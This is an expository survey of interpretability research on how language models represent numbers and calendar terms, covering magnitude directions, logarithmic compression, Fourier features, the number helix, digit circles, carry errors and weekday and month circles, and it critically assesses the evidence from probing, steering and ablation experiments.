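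In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use such directions to compare two people or places, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They shifted the activation at the second name along the first PLS direction. In Llama 3 8B, this flipped more answers about birth and death years than shifting it along a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. The gap was small for latitude, where the model was correct in only 56% of comparisons even with the best prompt. These experiments show that shifting the activation along this direction can change an answer, but not that the model needs this direction to answer.

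Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) studied bare numbers in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They fitted ridge probes to activations from addition problems with two- to ten-digit numbers. "Linearly" means that each probe's prediction is a linear function of the activation. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, so their success isn't evidence that the numbers themselves are evenly spaced along a line. The predictions followed the true values closely, but fewer than half were within 1% of them.

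Zhu and colleagues then added the probe's direction for the sum to six consecutive layers of Mistral 7B, and the model gave a larger answer in 73% of 1,000 problems. Any larger number counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, the answer went from 6455 to 12515. The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but not that the model reads a precise value from it.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the model adds without using the number's overall value. A probe can read the number so far at each digit, such as 567 at the 7 in 5678. In the problem 5678 + 1234, the researchers replaced the activation at the 7 with the one from the third digit of 9999, where the number so far is 999. If the model used that value, the sum should have changed by thousands. Instead, it rose from 6912 to 6932, as if the 7 had become a 9. The model seems to take only the digit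 from that position, which fits the periodic digit codes described in the next section.

### Evidence for compression

The method used to find a direction can hide how the numbers are spaced. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) took numbers close to successive powers of ten and projected their activations onto a line. It then estimated β, the ratio of each step between successive powers to the step before it. β would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced, because the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the one from 10 to 100, and 1 if they were spaced logarithmically.

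With principal component analysis, which doesn't use the numbers' values, β was between 0.54 and 1.33 in all six models. Switching to PLS raised β from 0.83 to 2.6 in Llama 2 7B, and from 1.05 to about 15 in Mistral 7B. PLS uses the values to find a direction that matches them, so it tends to find one along which large numbers are further apart.

The result is weak in Llama 3.1 8B, where the main component barely put the numbers in order, with a rank correlation of 0.41. Length is also a possible confound, because larger numbers have more digits, and the number of digits grows roughly as the logarithm of the number. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter sequences of matching lengths. In GPT-2 Large the letters showed almost no order, but in Pythia 2.8B they gave a β of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, close to the 0.54 and 0.94 for numbers. At least in Pythia, much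 of the apparent number line could be a measure of length.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tested the spacing more directly. Under Weber's law, people notice a difference between two quantities when it exceeds a fixed proportion of their size, so telling 100 from 110 is about as hard as telling 10 from 11. The study put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged each number's activations over the sentences, and measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs of numbers. The main models were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both trained to follow instructions.

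In Llama's best layers, the difference between logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in these distances, while the difference between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32%. The logarithm also explained more of the variation at each of the upper 16 layers in both models. The same was true of 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 lengths, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. The number of digits doesn't explain the pattern for numbers, since the logarithm by itself accounted for 55 to 63% of the variation and the digit count for only 8 to 15%.

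This is strong evidence that the scale is compressed, but weaker evidence that it is exactly logarithmic, because other smoothly compressed scales would give similar results. The distances are also between whole activations, so the numbers needn't lie on one straight line. AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing, and the probes used by Zhu and colleagues predicted logarithms, so there was little disagreement between them. The study nevertheless describes Zhu and colleagues as having found even spacing, and presents its own finding as settling the dispute.

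One possible cause of the compression is that small numbers are far more common in text. In a count of six million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n to the power −0.77. A model with limited capacity might perform best if it separates the common small numbers more finely. Nobody has tested this by training a model on text with a different mix of numbers.

A model can also space numbers well internally and still answer questions about them badly. Mistral had the same compressed geometry as Llama, but when asked which of two numerals was larger, such as 47 or 83, it was right only 50% of the time.

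### Pushing along the magnitude direction

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tested whether the models use the magnitude direction. It fitted a ridge probe to the logarithms of the 26 numbers, added the probe's direction to the activations on 200 comparison prompts at four strengths, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. Ten random directions served as controls.

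The test failed by the study's preregistered criterion. The prompts compared ordinary numerals, and the models were already right 97.6% and 99.4% of the time, which left the intervention almost no room to change anything. A follow-up used harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", on which Llama was right 78.6% of the time. At layer 5, pushing along the magnitude direction moved the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.07 times as much as pushing along random directions, and stronger pushes had larger effects. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.22 and the strength of the push made no difference.

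The study concludes that Llama's comparisons depend on early layers, where the geometry is weaker, rather than late ones. But the analysis was exploratory, and the contrast is less sharp in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.85 and 2.29.

The data also don't determine a unique direction, as the study acknowledges. The probe fits perfectly at every layer, but fitting it means solving 26 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have infinitely many exact solutions. The equations would almost certainly have exact solutions even if someone shuffled the 26 sizes at random. Any vector perpendicular to all 26 activations can be added to the weights without changing any of the 26 predictions, and such vectors span more than 4,000 dimensions.

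Ridge regression gives a solution with small weights, but the perfect fit is no evidence that the model reads magnitude along that direction. As a check, the study found that the main axis of variation among the 26 activations correlated above 0.80 with the logarithm. This makes a prominent magnitude axis likely, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction is the right one to push along. The weak effect at layer 23 could mean that the model doesn't use magnitude there, that it reads magnitude nonlinearly, or that the probe's direction was a poor one.

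### Centimetres against metres

A single magnitude direction isn't enough when the quantities have different units. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model has to combine each numeral with its unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* measures how close such a comparison is by a margin:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms of the numerals differ by 1.96 and those of the unit sizes differ by −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer.

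The study tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. Qwen3 4B was almost always right when one quantity was more than ten times the other, which corresponds to a margin above 1 or below −1. Its accuracy fell to between 75 and 79% when the margin was within 0.2 of zero.

A model that added the two exact differences would always be right, because their sum is the margin. The errors arise if it uses only coarse versions of them, such as which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. Compare these two pairs:

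- 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the second is longer
- 130 cm and 1.2 m, where the first is longer

In both pairs, the first numeral is larger and the second unit is larger. A rule that uses only these two facts must give the same answer for both, so it gets one of them wrong. On easier pairs, such as 3 cm and 50 m, both facts lead to the same answer.

The models' preferences fit this account well. For metric lengths with a margin within 0.2 of zero, the exact margin explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3 4B's preference between the two answers, while the two coarse facts explained 76%. The two quantities, converted to a common scale, explained under 4%.

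The researchers then used distributed alignment search to look for these differences inside the model. They learned one subspace for the difference between the numerals and another for the difference between the units, and replaced the value in each with the value from a different question. The model gave the answer implied by the new pair of differences 89.1% of the time, averaged over three layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 80.8% with subspaces for the two quantities on a common scale and 77.7% with subspaces for the four original numerals and units. It stayed near 50% with untrained random subspaces, and with the learned subspaces when the researchers swapped their inputs.

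This supports separate representations of the two differences, though the alternatives also did fairly well. The subspaces were large, taking up 1,024 of the model's 2,560 dimensions. The evidence that the model uses coarse cues comes from the errors. The swaps don't test this, because the researchers calculated the expected answer from the exact differences. The account covers only models that answer at once. A version of Qwen3 4B that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly before answering.

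### Removing the magnitude subspace

None of these experiments removes a magnitude subspace while a model compares numbers. Yadav (2026), in *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line*, did so in Qwen2.5 1.5B and reported the results in an informal blog post, which gives far less detail than a research paper would. The model answered questions of the form "is a > b?", and Yadav erased the subspace at every layer:

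| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.91 |
| Magnitude subspace removed | 0.53 |
| Random eight-dimensional subspaces removed | 0.67 ± 0.15 |

The score fell 38 points to 0.53, which is close to guessing, but removing random subspaces also lowered it by 24 points, and 0.53 lies within the spread of those random results. Much of the drop could therefore come from deleting any eight dimensions at every layer of a small model. Yadav doesn't report a refit check or a control using random subspaces with matched variance.

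The effects of Yadav's more selective deletions are harder to explain as general damage. Removing a subspace for the number of digits left accuracy at 0.90 on pairs of equal length, such as 347 and 892, but reduced it to 0.62 on pairs of different lengths. Removing a subspace for the leading digit reduced accuracy on pairs of equal length to about 0.50. One would expect these results if the model compares lengths first and then, if they match, leading digits. Yadav calls the pattern a double dissociation, but establishing one also requires the accuracy on pairs of different lengths after the leading-digit subspace is removed, which Yadav does not give.

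The magnitude and digit-count subspaces also overlapped heavily, with a cosine of about 0.89, so removing the magnitude subspace may have mostly removed information about digit count. In the 7B version of the model, removing the magnitude subspace again lowered accuracy, from about 0.92 to 0.55, but removing the digit-count subspace alone had a less selective effect.

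## Digits, remainders and the number helix

A rough number line can show which of two towns is larger, but adding 37 and 25 requires an exact answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a line would be precise enough for addition in GPT-J. They fitted a straight line to its activations for 0 to 99 after the first layer, with an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. They then added the points for two numbers and checked whether the result lay closest to the point for the correct sum. For sums below 100, it did less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

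Remainders can supply the missing precision. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 7 + 5 = 12, so 37 + 25 ends in 2. If a model has narrowed the sum to between 58 and 66 and also represents its last digit as 2, only 62 fits. The estimate of the sum can be rough, and the model only has to distinguish ten possible last digits.

### Fourier features

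Remainders fit on a circle. For a fixed period T, the number n gets the angle 360° × n / T, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle, which are called Fourier features. With a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 37 all share the point at 252°. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and full turns don't change the resulting point, just as adding tens doesn't change the last digit.

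In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that pretrained language models use such features. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of new sums right. For each attention step and MLP, they calculated how much its output raised the score of every number from 0 to 520, and split the resulting curve into waves. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. For whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 also repeats every 5, so it too depends only on the last digit. On the sum 15 + 93, one MLP raised the scores of all even numbers, while others raised the scores of all numbers near 108.

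Zhou and colleagues then deleted either the slow waves, with periods above about 10, or the fast ones. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Deleted from | Slow waves | Fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

When low-frequency waves were deleted from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Deleting high-frequency waves from attention instead caused errors of less than 6. The two deletions affected different parts of the answer, which general damage to the model would not easily explain.

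Models seem to learn the periodic features from ordinary text. A GPT-2 XL trained only on sums reached 94.44% accuracy but did not develop them. GPT-2 small reached 53.95% when trained the same way, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it a pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed.

### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one formula for the activation at the token of a number a:

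h = C · B(a)

B(a) is a list of nine numbers: a itself, then the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C has one column for each of them, which gives the direction where the model stores that coordinate. With a single period the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase on which each step goes up by one and turns by a fixed angle. With four periods, four circles share the same upward direction. For 37, the list is

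B(37) = (37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68, 0.73)

The last eight entries are easier to understand as angles, and the angles of 37 and 25 add up to those of 62:

| Period | 37 | 25 | Total | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

The model could identify a number from 0 to 99 using the period-100 circle alone only if it read the angle precisely, because neighbouring numbers are just 3.6 degrees apart. With an error of up to 10 degrees, a reading centred on 62 would leave 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 as candidates. On the period-10 circle, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so the same error would still leave only one possible last digit.

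The Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles, was first described in one-layer transformers trained on remainders. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J uses it for ordinary addition. Attention copies the helices for a and b to the "=" position, and the MLPs there build a helix for a + b. At some layers, a nine-parameter fit of the a + b helix described the activation at "=" better than 27 principal components did. The model got 80% of the test sums right with all but about 1% of its neurons held at their means, and the inputs to that 1% rose and fell with the same four periods as the helix.

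Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as the one for cos(a + b), but they couldn't isolate that calculation, so the central step in the addition is still unexplained. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J, so Llama may add partly by other means. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that probes for the helix features, fitted on addition, can also steer Llama's answers to calendar questions.

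### Swapping in a fitted helix

To choose the periods, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and looked for peaks in the activations. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out, although the peak at 2 vanished when they included 361. They added a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts these components from B(a), and converted the result back to the model's full width.

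A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so they tested it by patching. The model runs on a different sum, a′ + b, and at the token for a′ the researchers insert the activation that the helix formula predicts for a. They measure how much this raises the score of the correct answer to a + b. They did this in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only sums the model gets right, and compared the helix with four alternatives:

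- the real activation for a, in full
- its first nine principal components
- the four circles without the line
- a ninth-degree polynomial in a

The table gives the rise in score for GPT-J at each method's best layer, on addition and five other tasks.

| Task | Helix | Principal components | Circles | Polynomial | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
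| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 74% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. The result also held for numbers left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect, so having nine free coordinates doesn't by itself explain the result.

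The circles alone did nearly as well as the full helix, but this is weak evidence that the line hardly matters. Removing the line leaves some information about size, because the period-100 sine has a correlation of −0.78 with *a* over the range from 0 to 99.

The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation is the most informative of the three because the model only has to repeat *a*, so GPT-J must be using something about the number that the helix leaves out.

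The parity row is weak evidence for the helix. A ninth-degree polynomial can change direction at most eight times, so it can't follow the alternation between odd and even over 100 numbers. Yet inserting the polynomial fit raised the correct answer's score almost as much as inserting the full activation. The measure may reflect a general rise in the scores of both possible answers, 0 and 1.

### Deleting the helix

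Kantamneni and Tegmark also removed the helix subspace from GPT-J's activation at the token for *a*, one layer at a time. This hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. They conclude that the helix is necessary for addition.

The result is striking because the subspace has at most nine of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. But the comparison with the whole activation only sets an upper limit on the damage. It doesn't show how much damage a comparable deletion would do. Deleting nine random directions would be too weak a control, since they hold on average about 0.2% of an activation's squared length. A harder test would delete nine directions with as much variance as the helix, or the top nine principal components.

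The deletion also removes size, parity and last digit together, so it can't show which of them addition needs. As with the weekday circle, it can't show how the numbers are arranged within the subspace either. The patching results are better evidence about shape, because they compare fits with different shapes but similar numbers of dimensions.

The share of the causal effect that comes from the periodic directions also depends on the model. *Beyond the Readout* used distributed alignment search to learn which subspace to swap to change a number, then ranked the learned directions by how closely they matched the Fourier features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest matches accounted for most of the effect. In the newer Gemma 4 12B, most of the effect depended on directions outside the visible periodic pattern.

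### What is linear about a helix

A linear probe can read each coordinate of the helix, and the helix lies in a nine-dimensional subspace. It spans only eight of those dimensions, because the period-2 sine is 0 for every whole number. The helix is therefore linear by the broader definition of the linear representation hypothesis, which allows small subspaces. But only the first coordinate is a linear function of the number, while the others rise and fall as the number grows.

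This matters for steering because no fixed vector adds one to every number. On the period-10 circle, the direction of the step from n to n + 1 rotates by 36 degrees each time n increases by one, so it reverses after five steps. Adding 10 is simpler because it leaves the number's position on the circles for periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged and moves it only along the line and around the period-100 circle.

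Unlike the other periodic coordinates, parity lies along a single straight direction, because its circle shrinks to two points. As expected, the period-2 sine column in Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit was negligible. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found a similar arrangement for both numerals and number words, with odd and even numbers on opposite sides of an axis separate from size.

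The parity direction gives a linear probe information it can't get from the other circles. Odd and even digits alternate around the period-10 circle, so the best straight cut through it classifies only six of the ten digits correctly. However, position on that circle determines the last digit and therefore parity, so an MLP could recompute parity after a researcher deletes the parity direction.

### A circle for each digit

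In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) first examined the mistakes that models make. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. If it added positions on a noisy line, most wrong answers should be very close to the right one.

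The results for comparisons were similar. Llama chose the larger of two numbers correctly 94% of the time when they differed only in the units digit, 97% when they differed only in the tens and 92% when they differed only in the hundreds. If Llama represented numbers on a line, 121 and 171 should be much easier for it to tell apart than 121 and 122.

Levy and Geva therefore fitted a separate circular probe for each digit. Each probe consists of two weighted sums of the activation, trained to give the cosine and sine of the digit's angle on a circle of ten points. On numbers they hadn't used for fitting, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for digits in base 5 were right 67% and 72% of the time, and no other base exceeded 16%. A single circular probe for the whole number was right less than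 1% of the time.

These probes can't distinguish a circle of ten separate digits from the smooth circles of the helix. On a period-100 circle, the numbers from 30 to 39 lie between 108 and 140.4 degrees. Rotating the circle back by 16.2 degrees puts them all within 16.2 degrees of the point for the digit 3, which is close enough for the probe to round to 3. The same rotation works for every other tens digit, so a probe could decode the tens digit perfectly from a model that has no separate representation of it.

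To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3, which should change the digit by 5. For "375 + 0 =", flipping the tens digit should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a magnitude direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles influence the answer, but the edit rarely succeeds exactly, probably because the model has other copies of the digits or has already passed some of the information on.

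Levy and Geva suggest that representing a number digit by digit protects it against noise. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but is too small to change any digit that has its own circle.

A probe with many periods does even better. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built one from a fixed set of sines and cosines and applied it to the vectors in the models' lookup tables. It identified numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in most models, including numbers left out of its training, and consistently outperformed a linear probe for the value. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended this to the inner layers of six models.

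The probe misread four of Llama 3 1B's number vectors, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these to fit the pattern of the others, the error rate on sums involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment was small, but few studies of numbers have improved a model's behaviour by changing its representations. Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B showed little of the periodic pattern, yet it got 99.95% of its sums right, so a model can add well without number vectors of this kind.

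### Periodic peaks without readable remainders

Much of the early evidence for Fourier features consists of peaks at certain periods, but such peaks are nearly universal. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in word vectors that predate transformers, and even in a count of how often each number appears in text. The count presumably has peaks because people write round numbers more often.

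To see when number vectors with these peaks also contain usable remainders, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of text. They then fitted linear probes to the number vectors and scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Model | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
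| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, both recent recurrent designs, did about equally well. The LSTM, a much older one, had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but a linear probe could read nothing from it. The LSTM improved greatly once each layer added its output to its input, as transformer layers do.

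A peak depends only on how far apart the classes' averages are, while a probe also needs the members of each class to stay close together. Suppose a model stores n in one coordinate as

e(n) = (n mod 2) + B × ⌊n / 2⌋

The averages for odd and even numbers differ by 1 whatever B is, so the peak at period 2 always has the same height. If B is 0.01, the even numbers from 0 to 99 lie between 0 and 0.49 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.49, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. If B is 10, the numbers lie at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on. Odd and even numbers alternate along the whole line, so no threshold does much better than guessing.

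Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe needs some strength at the relevant period to succeed, but that no amount of strength guarantees success. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied so much along the relevant directions that the classes overlapped. The proof that some strength is necessary holds for probes trained with a convex loss, as theirs were, and the guarantee for LEACE has the same condition.

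The training text matters as well. Fu and colleagues altered it in several ways and measured how well a probe could read the last digit from the transformer's number vectors:

| Training text | Kappa for last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| No more than eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Split into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Split into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
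| Numbers replaced with sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Near 0 |

The peaks were almost the same in all of these models. They depend only on how often each number appears, while whether remainders can be read from the model also depends on the nearby words and other numbers. The model trained on unaltered text later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers much faster than the one trained on random replacements. This difference seems to matter for arithmetic, although the random replacements may have harmed the model in other ways.

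Training on addition alone can also produce remainders that probes can read, but only if the numbers are long enough to need several tokens. Each token then holds three digits, and the model has to predict the sum of two tokens, plus any carry, modulo 1,000. When every number and every sum fit into one token, the model didn't have to use remainders, and probes stayed near chance. Models trained on sums in base 15 developed remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

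In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for parity and last digit scored at least 99. Probes for the remainder after division by 7, which decimal notation doesn't make obvious, scored at or near chance in seven of the models but reached 84 in the largest, DeepSeek-V3. The helix has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so it has no coordinate for this remainder.

### Carries and near misses

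Most results on the helix concern numbers that fit into one token. Qwen3 reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, from left to right, so it has to work out the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3 4B using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

A shorter sum shows the idea. In 123 + 392 + 136, the digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, those in the tens column to 14 and those in the units column to 11. The columns to the right of the hundreds therefore contribute

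14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Wen and colleagues call this number the carry potential. Rounding it down gives the carry, 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6 and the sum is 651.

The proposed explanation is that the model holds a slightly noisy estimate of the carry potential and rounds it down. Errors should then cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, because a little noise can push the estimate across the boundary. The errors followed this pattern, and a curve with a noise level of 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in how often the model was off by one. At that noise level, a potential of 1.51 almost never gives the wrong carry, while one of 1.98 does so about 34% of the time.

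Probes at the last layer suggest that the carry is a larger source of error than the column sum. From a single activation, they predict the column's own sum modulo 10 with 98.6% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9%. When Wen and colleagues calculated each digit from separate probes for the column sum and the carry potential, accuracy was 86.7%. Using the true carry instead of the probe's prediction raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

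They also used the probes to check the model's answers and override a digit that didn't fit. This raised accuracy from 86.26% to 89.56%, slightly above the 89.13% they got by substituting the digit a probe predicted. The gain shows that information about the right digit is often still present in the model when it writes a wrong one.

The steering experiment is weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues averaged the activations from cases where the model correctly wrote 4, did the same for 5, and moved other activations along the line between the two averages. This switched the output between 4 and 5, more easily for activations near the boundary. But they did this at the last layer, just before the model computes its scores, where moving activations along that line should change the output whether or not the difference between the averages represents a carry.

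A wrong carry changes one digit by 1, so it can put the whole answer off by 10, 100 or more, much like the scattered errors in Llama. GPT-J makes similar mistakes for a different reason. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are too low by 10 and 27.9% are too high by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether missed carries explain this, but answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They attribute the errors to GPT-J's final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the answer is 62, the model also gives high scores to 52 and 72.

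## Weekdays and months as circles

Weekdays and months repeat, so one circle could hold everything a calendar question needs, whereas a circle can hold only part of a number, such as its last digit, because numbers never repeat. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, each is 360° / 7, or about 51.4°, from the next. Counting three days after Friday is then a turn of about 154.3° that ends at Monday, with no extra step for starting a new week. Language models do arrange the days this way. It's less clear whether they answer by turning around the circle, or whether the positions between two days mean anything.

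### Finding circles without looking for them

Engels and colleagues, who defined irreducible features, searched for such shapes without choosing a concept in advance. They started from the learned vectors of sparse autoencoders, the kind of network used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Training penalizes an autoencoder for every vector it uses to rebuild an activation. It therefore tends to represent a circle with many vectors spread around the rim, so that it can rebuild each point from only the few closest ones. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so grouping vectors by cosine similarity should put a whole circle into one cluster.

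They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results. They inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found circles for weekdays and months again, but no other clear case. The word "winter" fell between December and January on the month circle. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured how strongly the cluster was active and set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

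To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They combined every day with one to seven days, and every month with one to twelve months:

| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has both circles. A circle may reflect the text a model learned from. *Arithmetic in the Wild* attributes such shapes to the statistics of the training data, which a model can learn without using the shape to calculate.

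### Writing in another day

Engels and colleagues tested the two larger models by overwriting the day. At one layer, they did the following:

1. Collect the activations at the day's token and reduce them to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a circular probe, which consists of two weighted sums of these components that give the cosine and sine of the day's angle. Monday should give (1, 0) and Thursday (−0.90, 0.43).
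3. Choose a different day and write its point into the plane that the probe reads.
4. Set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts, and let the model continue.

As a formula, the new activation is

h′ = m + WᵀP⁺(c − PWm)

Here m is the average activation, the rows of W are the five principal components, and P is the probe. P⁺ turns a pair of probe readings back into five coordinates, and c is the point for the new day. The formula doesn't include the original activation h, so c is the only information about the day that remains at this token.

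Replacing Monday's point on the circle with Thursday's as a model processes "Two days from Monday is" should change its answer from Wednesday to Saturday. Engels and colleagues measured the old answer's score minus the new answer's. In the early layers, for both models and both tasks, replacing the point shifted this difference almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month.

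Writing in the point also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. That comparison is uneven because the five-component replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, which may have preserved traces of the old day. The effect of all these edits faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

The plane from the autoencoder cluster worked nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8 of Mistral, its average score difference on weekdays was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted probe (lower is better). When Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the autoencoder probe still gave −2.32 but the fitted probe gave 0.03, so the fitted probe seems to have picked up something specific to layer 8.

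The fourth step erases everything about the day except its two coordinates on the circle, so the result shows that those coordinates are enough for the model to read the day. It can't show that the model needs them, because the same step would erase any second copy of the day, such as one stored as seven separate directions. A test of necessity would erase the circle, keep everything else, and run a refit check.

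The experiment does not show that later layers use the circular arrangement either. Engels and colleagues also inserted points at other radii, from the centre out to twice the normal distance. They found that Mistral's answer followed the angle and concluded that the angle encodes the day. But a later layer that scored each day separately, by the dot product with that day's own point, would give the same pattern, because the highest score always goes to the day with the nearest angle, whatever the radius.

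### Six months after August is fourteen

If a model adds months by rotating around a circle, it should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with gaps of up to 24 months. The model was always right when the starting month's number plus the gap was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. For weekdays, with Monday as 1, the figures were 95% and 65%. The model seems to treat the year and the week as sequences with a beginning and an end.

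According to the study, Llama adds first and then converts the sum to a month. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The gap reaches the last token by about layer 15, and the starting month arrives a few layers later. The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn which subspaces to swap at that token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping an eight-dimensional subspace replaced the starting month as intended in 93.4% of cases, and swapping another replaced the gap in 97.5%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the whole answer worked in 85.2% of cases. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Plain sums such as "6+8=" show the same change at the same layer, although their inputs were harder to separate, with success rates just above 60%.

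If Llama rotated a month circle at layer 18, we would expect the answer to form a circle there too. Circular probes didn't reliably detect one at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because the probes used only the top five principal components. Engels and colleagues couldn't see the answer's circle in Mistral's top components either, but it appeared at layer 25 after they subtracted what the starting day and the gap each explained separately.

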